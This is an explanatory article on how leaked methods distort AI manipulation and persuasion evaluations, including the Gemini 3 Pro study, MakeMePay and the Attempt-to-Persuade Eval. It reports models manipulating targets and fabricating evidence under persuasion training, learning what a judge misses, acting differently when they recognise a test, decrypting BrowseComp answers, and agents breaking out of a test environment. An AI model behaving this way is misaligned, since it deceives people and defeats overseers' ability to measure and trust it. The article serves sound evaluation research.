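# Keeping AI persuasion and manipulation evaluations valid after their methods leak

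## What manipulation evaluations measure and what makes a score valid

A manipulation evaluation tests how well an AI system can change what people believe or do, or how readily it uses underhand means to do so. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own studies. The scores bear on release decisions and on compliance with European law. Each test consists of scenarios that describe a situation, give the model a goal and set a rule for scoring what happens. Like an exam question, a scenario measures little once the candidates have seen it. A model may have met a published scenario in its training data, its developer may have tuned it on similar scenarios, and the people it tries to influence may know what the researchers are looking for. The score can then change even if the model's ability to manipulate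 stays the same. To work out how much the score has changed, evaluators need a clear idea of what it meant before the leak.

### Terms and designs

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for instance by playing on fear or misstating the facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, which manipulation gets around. Deception, which deliberately plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion because it takes options away by force, and nudging because it rearranges how options appear.

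Manipulation can do harm in two ways. An attempt to get around someone's reasoning is objectionable even when it fails, so evaluators measure propensity, which is how often the model attempts manipulation or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A successful attempt may also leave the person worse off, so evaluators measure efficacy, which is how far people (or simulated people) change their beliefs or behaviour after interacting with the model. Efficacy can include legitimate persuasion, because a participant whose opinion shifted may simply have heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and do not claim that every shift it records came from manipulation.

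Evaluators mostly use one of three designs. The first is a study with human participants, who state a view, talk to the model and then state their view again. This is the only design that measures an effect on people, but it is slow and expensive, and research ethics forbid doing participants real harm to measure it.

A cheaper option replaces the person with a second model, the simulated target, and makes the test a game with a clear winner. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. Simulated targets can also help measure propensity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro discusses a decision with a chatbot playing the user who has to make it, and evaluators count the manipulative tactics in the transcripts.

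The third design measures a model's willingness to persuade, without measuring any effect on a target. The evaluator writes a set of requests to persuade someone of something, often something harmful, and counts how often the model complies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* applies one such test, the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, to successive models. The count is a loose proxy for propensity to manipulate, because a model can agree to argue for a bad cause and then argue honestly. It also doesn't show whether anyone would change their mind.

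### Google DeepMind's study of March 2026

The study by Akbulut and colleagues is the fullest published example of the first design. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of domain (public policy, finance or health) and country. There were 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Every participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of static flip cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards deliberately favoured one answer, as the model did, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The chatting participants were split into two groups, which differed in the model's hidden instructions. Under "explicit steering", the prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative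 tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt gave the covert goal without the tactics and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to commit in principle and whether to commit money. Both decisions appeared to have real consequences.

| Domain | View on the 0–100 scale | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
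|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Signing a petition | Giving up part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning non-profit |
| Finance | Split of a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Seeing a financial adviser | Staking a further bonus ($1 in the US) on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Seeing a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

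The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as a debriefing explained at the end.

The researchers turned the change of view into two yes-or-no outcomes: whether participants who started neutral or on the model's side strengthened their belief, and whether those who started opposed flipped. For each outcome, the study reports an odds ratio comparing participants who chatted with the model to those who read the cards. If 40% of the chatting participants flipped and 25% of the card readers did, the odds would be 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, for a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking to the model made no difference compared with reading the cards.

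In public policy, both versions of the prompt beat the cards on every measure except money, and neither beat the other. In finance, both beat the cards on strengthened beliefs, flipped beliefs and money, but the explicit instruction to manipulate helped only with strengthening beliefs. In health, the model flipped more beliefs than the cards when explicitly steered, but strengthened fewer than the cards when given only a covert goal. The cards may partly explain the health results, because those experiments passed them off as focus-group reviews and they were unusually convincing. An odds ratio depends on its baseline as much as on the model, so a low score in health need not mean that the model argued badly. The researchers also suspect that safety training made Gemini stiffer on medical subjects, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

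Results differed by country as well. Of 24 comparisons that set India against Britain or America, 22 showed a significant difference.

To measure propensity, the team had a language model judge mark eight tactics in the transcripts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings, sowing doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the prompt told the tested model to use them, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave it only a covert goal. Both figures cover only the public policy conversations because the team had checked the judge only on that kind of material. When the team replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the rates rose under both prompts.

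The explicit prompt more than tripled the rate of manipulative responses but produced no detectable gain in efficacy in the same domain. Propensity did not reliably predict efficacy at the level of single tactics either. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group or raising doubt about the participant's surroundings was associated with more. No tactic showed a significant link to what participants did with their signatures or money. These correlations cannot settle which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to guilt mostly when a participant was already resisting. Still, the results show that an evaluator cannot estimate influence by counting tactics in transcripts, or infer from a null result in a human study that the model does not use manipulative tactics.

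### A test can be unrealistic, or it can leak

Two other studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other about how dangerous persuasive AI is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including experts, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.6 points further than winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length did.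 The AI's advantage probably came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 when slowed, and across conditions the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by about three times as much as the canvassers did.

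The team resurveyed participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot app, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive chat on the subject. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just touches zero, while the single open chat moved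 them by 0.36. On a ballot measure, those effects would translate into roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

Because the two effects come from the same pool of people and the same issue, differences in the sample are unlikely to explain the gap between them. Much of the gap comes from how rarely the stealth group encountered the message. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten of its members never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to the app to encourage talk about the economy. But a passing remark in a conversation about something else had a weak effect even when it reached people. After adjusting for those the message never reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open chat.

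Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that chatbots pose to democracies. That seems right for the threat they had in mind, a company that quietly slants a general-purpose assistant. The conclusion applies less well to a campaign or a fraudster who starts the conversation and chooses the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way texting. The stealth instruction was also deliberately mild, and nobody had trained the models for persuasion.

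This dispute is about whether the test represents ordinary use, not about a leak. Even with new, secret prompts, a score from an open, paid, 15-minute chat would have been a poor guide to what happens when people use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets. The fault, if there is one, is present from the first day and affects every tested model in roughly the same way, so a ranking of models may still be valid. To fix it, evaluators have to change the design, for instance by measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use.

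A leak, by contrast, begins at a certain date and affects only some models, depending on when and on what their developers trained them. It therefore undermines comparisons between models first. When the March 2026 study appeared, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run the human experiments. The study's appendices print the policies, the arguments on the cards and the wording of the petitions. Publication did not make the experiments less realistic, but an evaluator who reuses those scenarios can no longer assume they are new to any model trained later.

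### Validity, and who relies on the scores

In psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, validity is how well the evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score, rather than a property of the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion and not another. For example, the figure of 30.3% is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro will use manipulative tactics in policy discussions when a prompt tells it to, but no evidence that the model manipulates its users a third of the time.

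Basing a decision on a score requires several inferences. The scoring must be accurate, which in the DeepMind study means that the automated judge detects an appeal to guilt when one occurs. Performance on the chosen scenarios must represent performance on all the similar scenarios the evaluator might have chosen. That performance must also carry over from the laboratory to ordinary life, and the result must justify the decision. The field experiment gives reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. A leak weakens the inference from the chosen scenarios to similar ones, because a model that has learned the chosen scenarios may do far better or worse on them than on others of the same kind.

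Google DeepMind is one of the organisations whose decisions depend on this chain. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The level for harmful manipulation, which the company marks as exploratory, concerns a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets an alert threshold below this level. If a model crosses the threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan, which may add new safeguards or, if the risk still looks acceptable, move the threshold. Once a model reaches the level, the company's governance body must accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk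 is tolerable, before outside deployment.

That judgement rests mainly on efficacy scores. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in an efficacy study with 610 participants. The model beat the flip cards on most measures, did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored well below the alert threshold, so the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but propensity played a secondary role because the critical level concerns capability. Much of the reassurance comes from comparing two models' scores on the same test. If one model had prior knowledge of the scenarios, the comparison would lose most of its meaning, and the problem might not be visible in the scores.

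European regulation creates a second set of users. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission accepts adherence to a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that the code requires providers to assess in every case: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive cyber capability, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition of harmful manipulation, which includes "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. At a minimum, signatories must complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market, according to the text in the Future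 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Act's rules become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones.

Both uses require a large extrapolation, even when the scenarios have not leaked. A company board or regulator wants to know about harm to large numbers of people, which no ethical experiment can produce, so it has to infer that risk from experiments on topics such as fictitious supplements.

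### Item response theory

Exam boards have a standard tool for keeping the difficulty of the questions apart from the ability of the candidates, and it makes the effect of a leak easy to state. A raw percentage mixes the two together: a model that wins 40% of hard scenarios may well be a better manipulator than one that wins 60% of easy ones. Item response theory separates them by modelling the chance of success on each question, or item. Its two-parameter version puts the probability that a candidate of ability θ succeeds on an item at

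P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which by convention 0 is the average of some reference group and 1 is a standard deviation. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination says how sharply the chance of success climbs around that point. An item with a low a hardly distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones.

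In a manipulation test, the model is the candidate and the scenario is the item. Success might mean that a simulated target pays or that a human participant's belief changes. With human participants, P is an average over the people the evaluator assigns at random. Suppose a scenario has a = 1.5 and b = 1, and a model has θ = 0.5. Then a(θ − b) is −0.75, and P is 1 / (1 + e^0.75), or about 0.32, so the model should succeed in about a third of its attempts.

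Now suppose the next version has the winning strategy for this scenario in its training data but is otherwise no more persuasive, and its success rate rises to 68%. An evaluator who solves the equation for θ with the old values of a and b will get 1.5, a gain of a full standard deviation, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. The success rate rose because the scenario became easier for this one model. The theory assumes that a and b are the same for everyone who takes the test, which is false when one model already knows the winning strategy.

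The tool does not transfer perfectly to AI evaluations. An exam board can estimate discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from thousands of candidates, while an evaluator has perhaps a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Running each model through a scenario hundreds of times measures that model's success rate precisely but adds no new candidates, so the estimates of a and b stay rough. It may be better to assume one value of a for all scenarios than to estimate many values badly.

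A single θ also probably can't describe a model across domains. Akbulut and colleagues found that success in one domain did not predict success in another, which suggests that finance, health and public policy need separate scales. Propensity also needs its own scale, where θ is the model's tendency to manipulate and b is how strongly a scenario discourages manipulation.

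## What can leak and which way it moves the score

How a leak affects a manipulation test's score depends on what leaked and who learned it. A winning strategy is one of several things that can leak. The tested model can be trained on the test or look it up during a run. A developer can also try several versions of a model on a published test and release the one that scores best, without any of the test's scenarios entering a training set. A simulated target is also a model, so it may have been trained on the test too.

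### The parts of a test

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) published almost every part of the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval in *It's the Thought that Counts*, so the eval is a convenient inventory of what can leak. The tested model is instructed to persuade a simulated user of a statement. A second model plays the user, and a third, the judge, decides whether each of the tested model's messages attempts to persuade.

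The scenario text here is a list of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to incitements to violence. A model may recognise a statement from its training data, and a developer can train the model to refuse it. Leaked scenario text can also affect how human targets respond. Anyone who has read the appendices published by Akbulut and colleagues knows that the non-profits in their study are fictitious, and may not treat the decision to donate as real.

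System prompts are the standing instructions that each model receives. The tested model's prompt normally begins with the same sentence in every conversation, so a model could learn to recognise it as the start of a test. The simulated user's prompt would help a model more in persuading that user, because it describes how the user will behave. In the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, the simulated user starts with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100 and has instructions to resist or give way as a real person with that belief would.

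A leaked scoring rule mostly helps the model and its developer. Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made AI tests, includes a public version of the test, *APE*, whose headline figure covers only the tested model's first message. A model that held back at first and began arguing in its second message would get a clean score.

The judge's instructions define what counts as an attempt or as a manipulative tactic. A developer who trains a model against these instructions may teach it to avoid the tactics, or only to phrase them in ways the judge misses.

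Winning strategies tend to leak through the results because evaluators quote transcripts to explain a score. A later model can score higher by copying a leaked strategy, but it can also score lower if participants have read about the strategy and resist it.

The last item is the generator, the procedure that writes the scenarios. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write the harmless and controversial statements. For the plainly harmful ones, they used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It produced 20 short titles for each of five kinds of harm, then expanded each title into a sentence. They published the procedure but withheld the details of how they removed the safeguards. A developer who has a generator can produce any number of similar statements and train on them. New scenarios from the same generator will then resemble the model's training data, even if nobody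 has published them.

### Five routes into the model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the countermeasure that fails to stop it. They first ask whether the information reached the model in training or during the run. If it arrived in training, they ask whether it concerned the test item itself, the material behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern the item follows. Their examples come from fields such as medicine and mathematics, but each kind of contamination has a counterpart in manipulation testing.

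Direct contamination means the test item itself reached the training data, as would happen if a developer's web crawl picked up the 600 statements. Paraphrases and translations count too. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on those tests, and filters that look for matching text missed the reworded items. Changing the names and a few phrases in a leaked scenario therefore gives little protection.

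In derivative contamination, a secret item is based on a public source. For example, an evaluator might write private scenarios from published court reports of romance fraud. The model hasn't been trained on the scenarios, but it may have learned from the reports which approaches made victims pay. Angulo and colleagues suggest writing items that draw on several sources, so that no single document holds the answer.

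Temporal contamination occurs when a fact that was unknown when the evaluator wrote an item later becomes public. For example, a scenario written during a drug trial might require the model to sell shares in the drug company, with the judge counting any confident claim about the trial's result as a fabrication. If a model was trained after the trial ended, its training data may include the result, so the same claim no longer shows a willingness to lie. Most manipulation scenarios don't depend on a future outcome, so this route probably matters least here.

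Distributional contamination occurs when a new test item follows a familiar pattern. A secret game in which a landlord talks a tenant out of a deposit shares no details with MakeMePay, but a model that has practised many two-player money games will be prepared for it. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to choose in advance changes that should not affect the score, such as different names and amounts, and to report whether it moves. This check misses a model that has learned to exploit the game's structure rather than its wording, because that model will do equally well on every variant.

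The last route is acquired contamination, where the model finds the information during the test. It may come across the target's instructions in a file on the same machine, find the public code through a web search, or break out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a cyber-capability test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents broke out. By OpenAI's account, most of them had already worked out how the test generated its answers, a method anyone could recover from its published code. Scores from the same test can therefore mean different things with and without web access.

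Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that keeping a test set private closes only the direct route. This is nearly true by definition, since they classify a case as direct if privacy would have prevented it. The claim is still a useful warning to evaluators who think a private scenario bank is enough, but it does not show how often the other four routes distort a score. The boundaries of the routes are also hard to apply. When two outside coders used the scheme to judge what 38 published documents disclosed about contamination, they often disagreed about whether the acquired route applied. None of the documents addressed all five routes.

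The scheme has two gaps for manipulation tests. First, it tracks information about the *answer*, and a manipulation scenario has no answer key. The nearest equivalent is a winning strategy in an efficacy test, or the expected refusal in a propensity test. Second, it covers only information that reaches the tested model, so it leaves out cases where the target knows too much.

### The direction of the error

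Leaks do not all push scores the same way. The table gives the usual direction for each.

| What leaked, and to whom | Score affected | Usual direction | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning strategies or the target's instructions, to the model | Efficacy against a simulated target | Up | More dangerous than it is |
| The requests, to a developer who trains the model to refuse them | Propensity | Down | Safer than it is |
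| The judge's instructions, to the model or its developer | Propensity | Down | Safer than it is |
| The purpose or method of the test, to the target | Efficacy | Down | Safer than it is |
| The scoring rule, to the model or its developer | Either | Up for efficacy, down for propensity | Either |

The best evidence for the first row comes from experiments that train models to persuade a simulated target. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a game from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The tested model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them over many attempts almost entirely for how far the juror's belief moved.

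They then tested the models on 100 cases kept out of training, with a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, the smaller model raised that probability by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Keeping the test cases private did not keep the scores comparable, because the models had practised the same game against the same juror. The models also learned to invent more evidence, going from about one fabrication per game to more than six.

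Training of this kind is much stronger exposure than reading about a tactic, so the experiment shows how large the effect can get rather than how large it usually is. Some of the gain may also be real ability rather than exploitation of one target's quirks. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained against one simulated target also improved against two others, and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) found that a learned strategy transferred to targets not used in training. But all these targets were language models, and people may respond differently.

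The experiment by Wei and colleagues also illustrates the problem with a known judge. In a further round of training, they penalised the models for each underhand strategy that a judge model found. The number of such strategies fell by more than half, with most of the reduction in coercive language and less in false or distorted claims. But the same judge also counted the strategies afterwards, so the models may have become more honest, or they may partly have learned what this judge overlooks. A second judge not used in the training would help to distinguish between these explanations.

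For a release decision, the dangerous errors are the ones that lower a score. A deflated propensity score may lead a developer to leave out safeguards it needs, whereas an inflated efficacy score may lead it to add unnecessary ones. An important exception to the table is that an inflated score can also hide danger when it belongs to the older model in a comparison. Suppose the old model's true success rate is 40%, but it scores 60% because it has learned a leaked strategy. If the new model scores 60% on ability alone, the comparison will show no change, although the true rate has risen by 20 points.

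The effects of leaks on a score can also cancel out. MakeMePay instructs the tested model to act as a con artist, so a developer who trains the model to refuse that role will lower its efficacy score, even if the model has also learned the winning strategy. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

MakeMePay shows how much the effect of a leaked strategy can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI has made the code public, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the game. The tested model plays a con artist trying to get money from a "mark", played by GPT-4o. The mark believes it has just received $100 and has instructions to use the money rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each tested model and reported both the share of conversations in which the mark paid anything and the share of the available $100,000 that it paid.

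GPT-4.5 had the highest payment rate, at 57%, but deep research, an OpenAI research agent that ran without web browsing in this test, took the largest share of the money, at 21%. OpenAI found the reason in the transcripts, where GPT-4.5 had come up with the tactic of asking for only two or three dollars. The system card quotes one such request.

The payment rate rewards this tactic because it counts a $2 gift the same as a $100 one. A con artist who got $3 in 57% of 1,000 games would collect $1,710, or 1.7% of the money available. One who took the full $100 in 21% of games would collect $21,000. The first would be far ahead on payments and the second far ahead on dollars. (Deep research must in fact have been paid in at least 21% of its games, since no game can yield more than $100.)

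Suppose a later model would normally get an average of $40 in 20% of games, or 8% of the money. If it learns the published tactic and gets $3 in 57% of games instead, its payment rate nearly triples while its total winnings fall by more than three-quarters. An evaluator who reports only the payment rate will conclude that the new model is much more manipulative. Reporting both figures lets the evaluator see that the model has changed its tactics.

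A leak could also raise the dollar total, since someone could publish a tactic for extracting large sums. The payment rate can still be a useful measure of harm, because a fraudster who can contact a million people may well prefer a small sum from most of them to a large sum from a few. Both figures are worth keeping because a single leaked tactic is unlikely to raise them by the same amount.

There is no sign that GPT-4.5 had learned the tactic from a leak. The risk applies to later models, which can learn both the tactic and the rules of the game. The public version, Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay*, lets anyone choose between three sets of instructions for the mark. One warns the mark that the other player will try to deceive it and tells it not to give money away for any reason, so an evaluator can see how a forewarned target behaves. The public version reports both the payment rate and the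 total donated, but it runs only 20 games by default. With 20 games, a payment rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a leak.

In the companion game, MakeMeSay, the tested model must get its target to say a secret codeword. It wins only if the target says the word first and then, after learning about the game, cannot guess the word. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o, and deep research won 24%. Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay* lists earlier results of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1.

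The codeword lists are also public, but they help the tested model little because it gets the codeword at the start of each game. They could help the target more. If an evaluator replaced GPT-4o as the target with a newer model that had seen the lists in training, the new target might guess the codeword more often. The tested model would then lose games it used to win, so the leak would make it look safer.

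OpenAI has used these two games to assess persuasion risk. It rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion and described the model's results on the games as state of the art. But in the same document, it said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on personalisation, scale and repeated contact.

### The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval before and after publication

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval raises the opposite worry, that a published test will make models look safer. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and several universities developed it, and FAR.AI released it in August 2025. GPT-4o plays both the simulated user and the judge. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. When Kowal and colleagues varied the judge and the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the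 plainly harmful topics, which include violence, torture and human trafficking, ranged from 56% to 74%.

The original results in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) showed a gap in safety training. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The team showed early results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that Google quickly began work on a fix. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts than the May version, with a drop of about 50 percentage points on some kinds of harm.

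In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* added results for newer models. The table shows these alongside results for older models, including three that Inspect Evals retested in March 2026. All the figures are for plainly harmful topics.

| Model | Released before or after the test | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Before | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Before | 3% |
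| GPT-4.1 | Before | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Before | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Before | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | After | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | After | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | After | About 25% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 have at least two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic may have taught their models a general rule against persuading people to commit serious crimes. Or they may have trained the models on the published statements, or on close copies, so that the models refuse those requests but would comply with others. Either would produce near-zero scores on the published topics, which are the topics the February tests used. Telling the two explanations apart would require new requests of a kind the developers had not seen.

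Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. Two of the older models were already at or close to zero, so a developer doesn't need the published test to get there. The test also exposed a gap that was an obvious target for general training, since the models already refused direct help with the same crimes. This evidence doesn't rule out training on the test, though. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out shortly before FAR.AI released the work publicly, were already near zero in preliminary tests, but the timing doesn't settle the matter because the developers had seen the work before its release.

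Gemini 3 Pro's results show that publishing a test does not by itself lower scores. The test was public, and Google had known about it for months and had already improved one model in response, yet its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request at the low reasoning setting. A leak lowers a propensity score only if someone trains the model to refuse or the model learns from its training data that it should. Training on the original paper could in principle have the opposite effect, because it prints conversations in which models comply. However, the Gemini 3 Pro result does not show that exposure is harmless, because it is unclear whether the model's training data included the test.

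The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro looks far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35% at the low setting, but somewhat better at the high setting. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences, one announcing a study of persuasion and the other urging the model to argue as if its life depended on it. Changes of this size could hide the effect of a leak or be mistaken for one, so an evaluator who suspects a leak should first rerun both models with the same prompt and comparable reasoning settings.

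## Models that recognise a published test

A leaked scenario can affect a model's score even if it doesn't reveal a winning strategy, because the model may learn to recognise the scenario as a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It matters in a propensity test, which is meant to measure how often the model manipulates people when it takes the situation to be real. A model that recognises the test and behaves well until it ends will get a low manipulation score that doesn't predict its behaviour in use.

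Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, describes a model that concluded it was in a simulated test and considered refusing a hazardous task, but went ahead partly because it reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done". A model prompted to persuade someone could likewise decide that the evaluator wants a refusal, or a convincing performance.

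Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task about cheating, and the models were told about the test rather than left to notice it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

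A leaked method may affect a model's scores even if no test scenarios leak with it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models trained on information about how evaluations work may score as safer without mentioning a test.

### A known scenario and the general look of a test

A model can recognise a particular published scenario, or it can notice that a conversation looks like a test. Rewording the scenario helps only with the first problem.

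*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model began with ordinary searches, grew suspicious of the question's odd structure and then used public material to work out which benchmark it came from. It found the decryption key in the public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Rewording the question might have stopped the model from identifying the test, but probably not from becoming suspicious.

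No matter how an evaluator rewords the DeepMind finance scenario, the model will still get a system prompt with a hidden goal and talk to a stranger who is choosing between a safe fund and a risky one.

EvalDetectBench measures how recognisable tests are in general. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each one to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a real need or measured performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

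The tool works with any test built on the Inspect framework, so an evaluator can use it to check how recognisable the public versions of MakeMePay and the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval are. The results depend on the question asked. GPT-5.4 almost never called transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where they came from. The results also depend on the comparison transcripts, because models judge conversations written by Claude to be more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini. Li and colleagues therefore recommend taking the real conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

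### A check with substituted names

The finance scenario published by Akbulut and colleagues includes two fictitious funds, the "Global Steady Fund" and the "Future Innovation Fund". Evaluators can use these names to check whether a later model recognises the scenario.

Evaluators can start by asking the model about the names in fresh conversations, with web access off. One prompt might give it the first fund and ask which fund the study paired with it, and another might ask what the Future Innovation Fund is. Evaluators can then ask similar questions about newly invented names, such as the "World Anchor Fund" and the "Next Horizon Fund", after checking that no real fund uses them. The published names are made of ordinary words, so any model can guess that the Future Innovation Fund invests in technology. It is much better evidence of exposure if the model names the partner fund or describes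 the DeepMind study.

The evaluator should then run the scenario with each pair of names, changing nothing else, and compare how often the model uses manipulative tactics. The prompt that gives the model a covert goal without listing tactics suits this best, because it leaves the choice of tactics to the model. The DeepMind team validated its judge only on public policy conversations, so the evaluator must first check it against human labels on finance conversations. The evaluator should also replace the names with "Fund A" and "Fund B" before the judge reads the transcripts, in case the judge recognises them as well.

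Here is an example with invented numbers. The evaluator runs 400 conversations per version with a new model and 400 per version with an older model whose training ended before the study appeared. The table shows how many conversations contained at least one manipulative tactic.

| Invented data | Published names | Substituted names | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 72 of 400 (18%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 10 points (4.2 to 15.8) |
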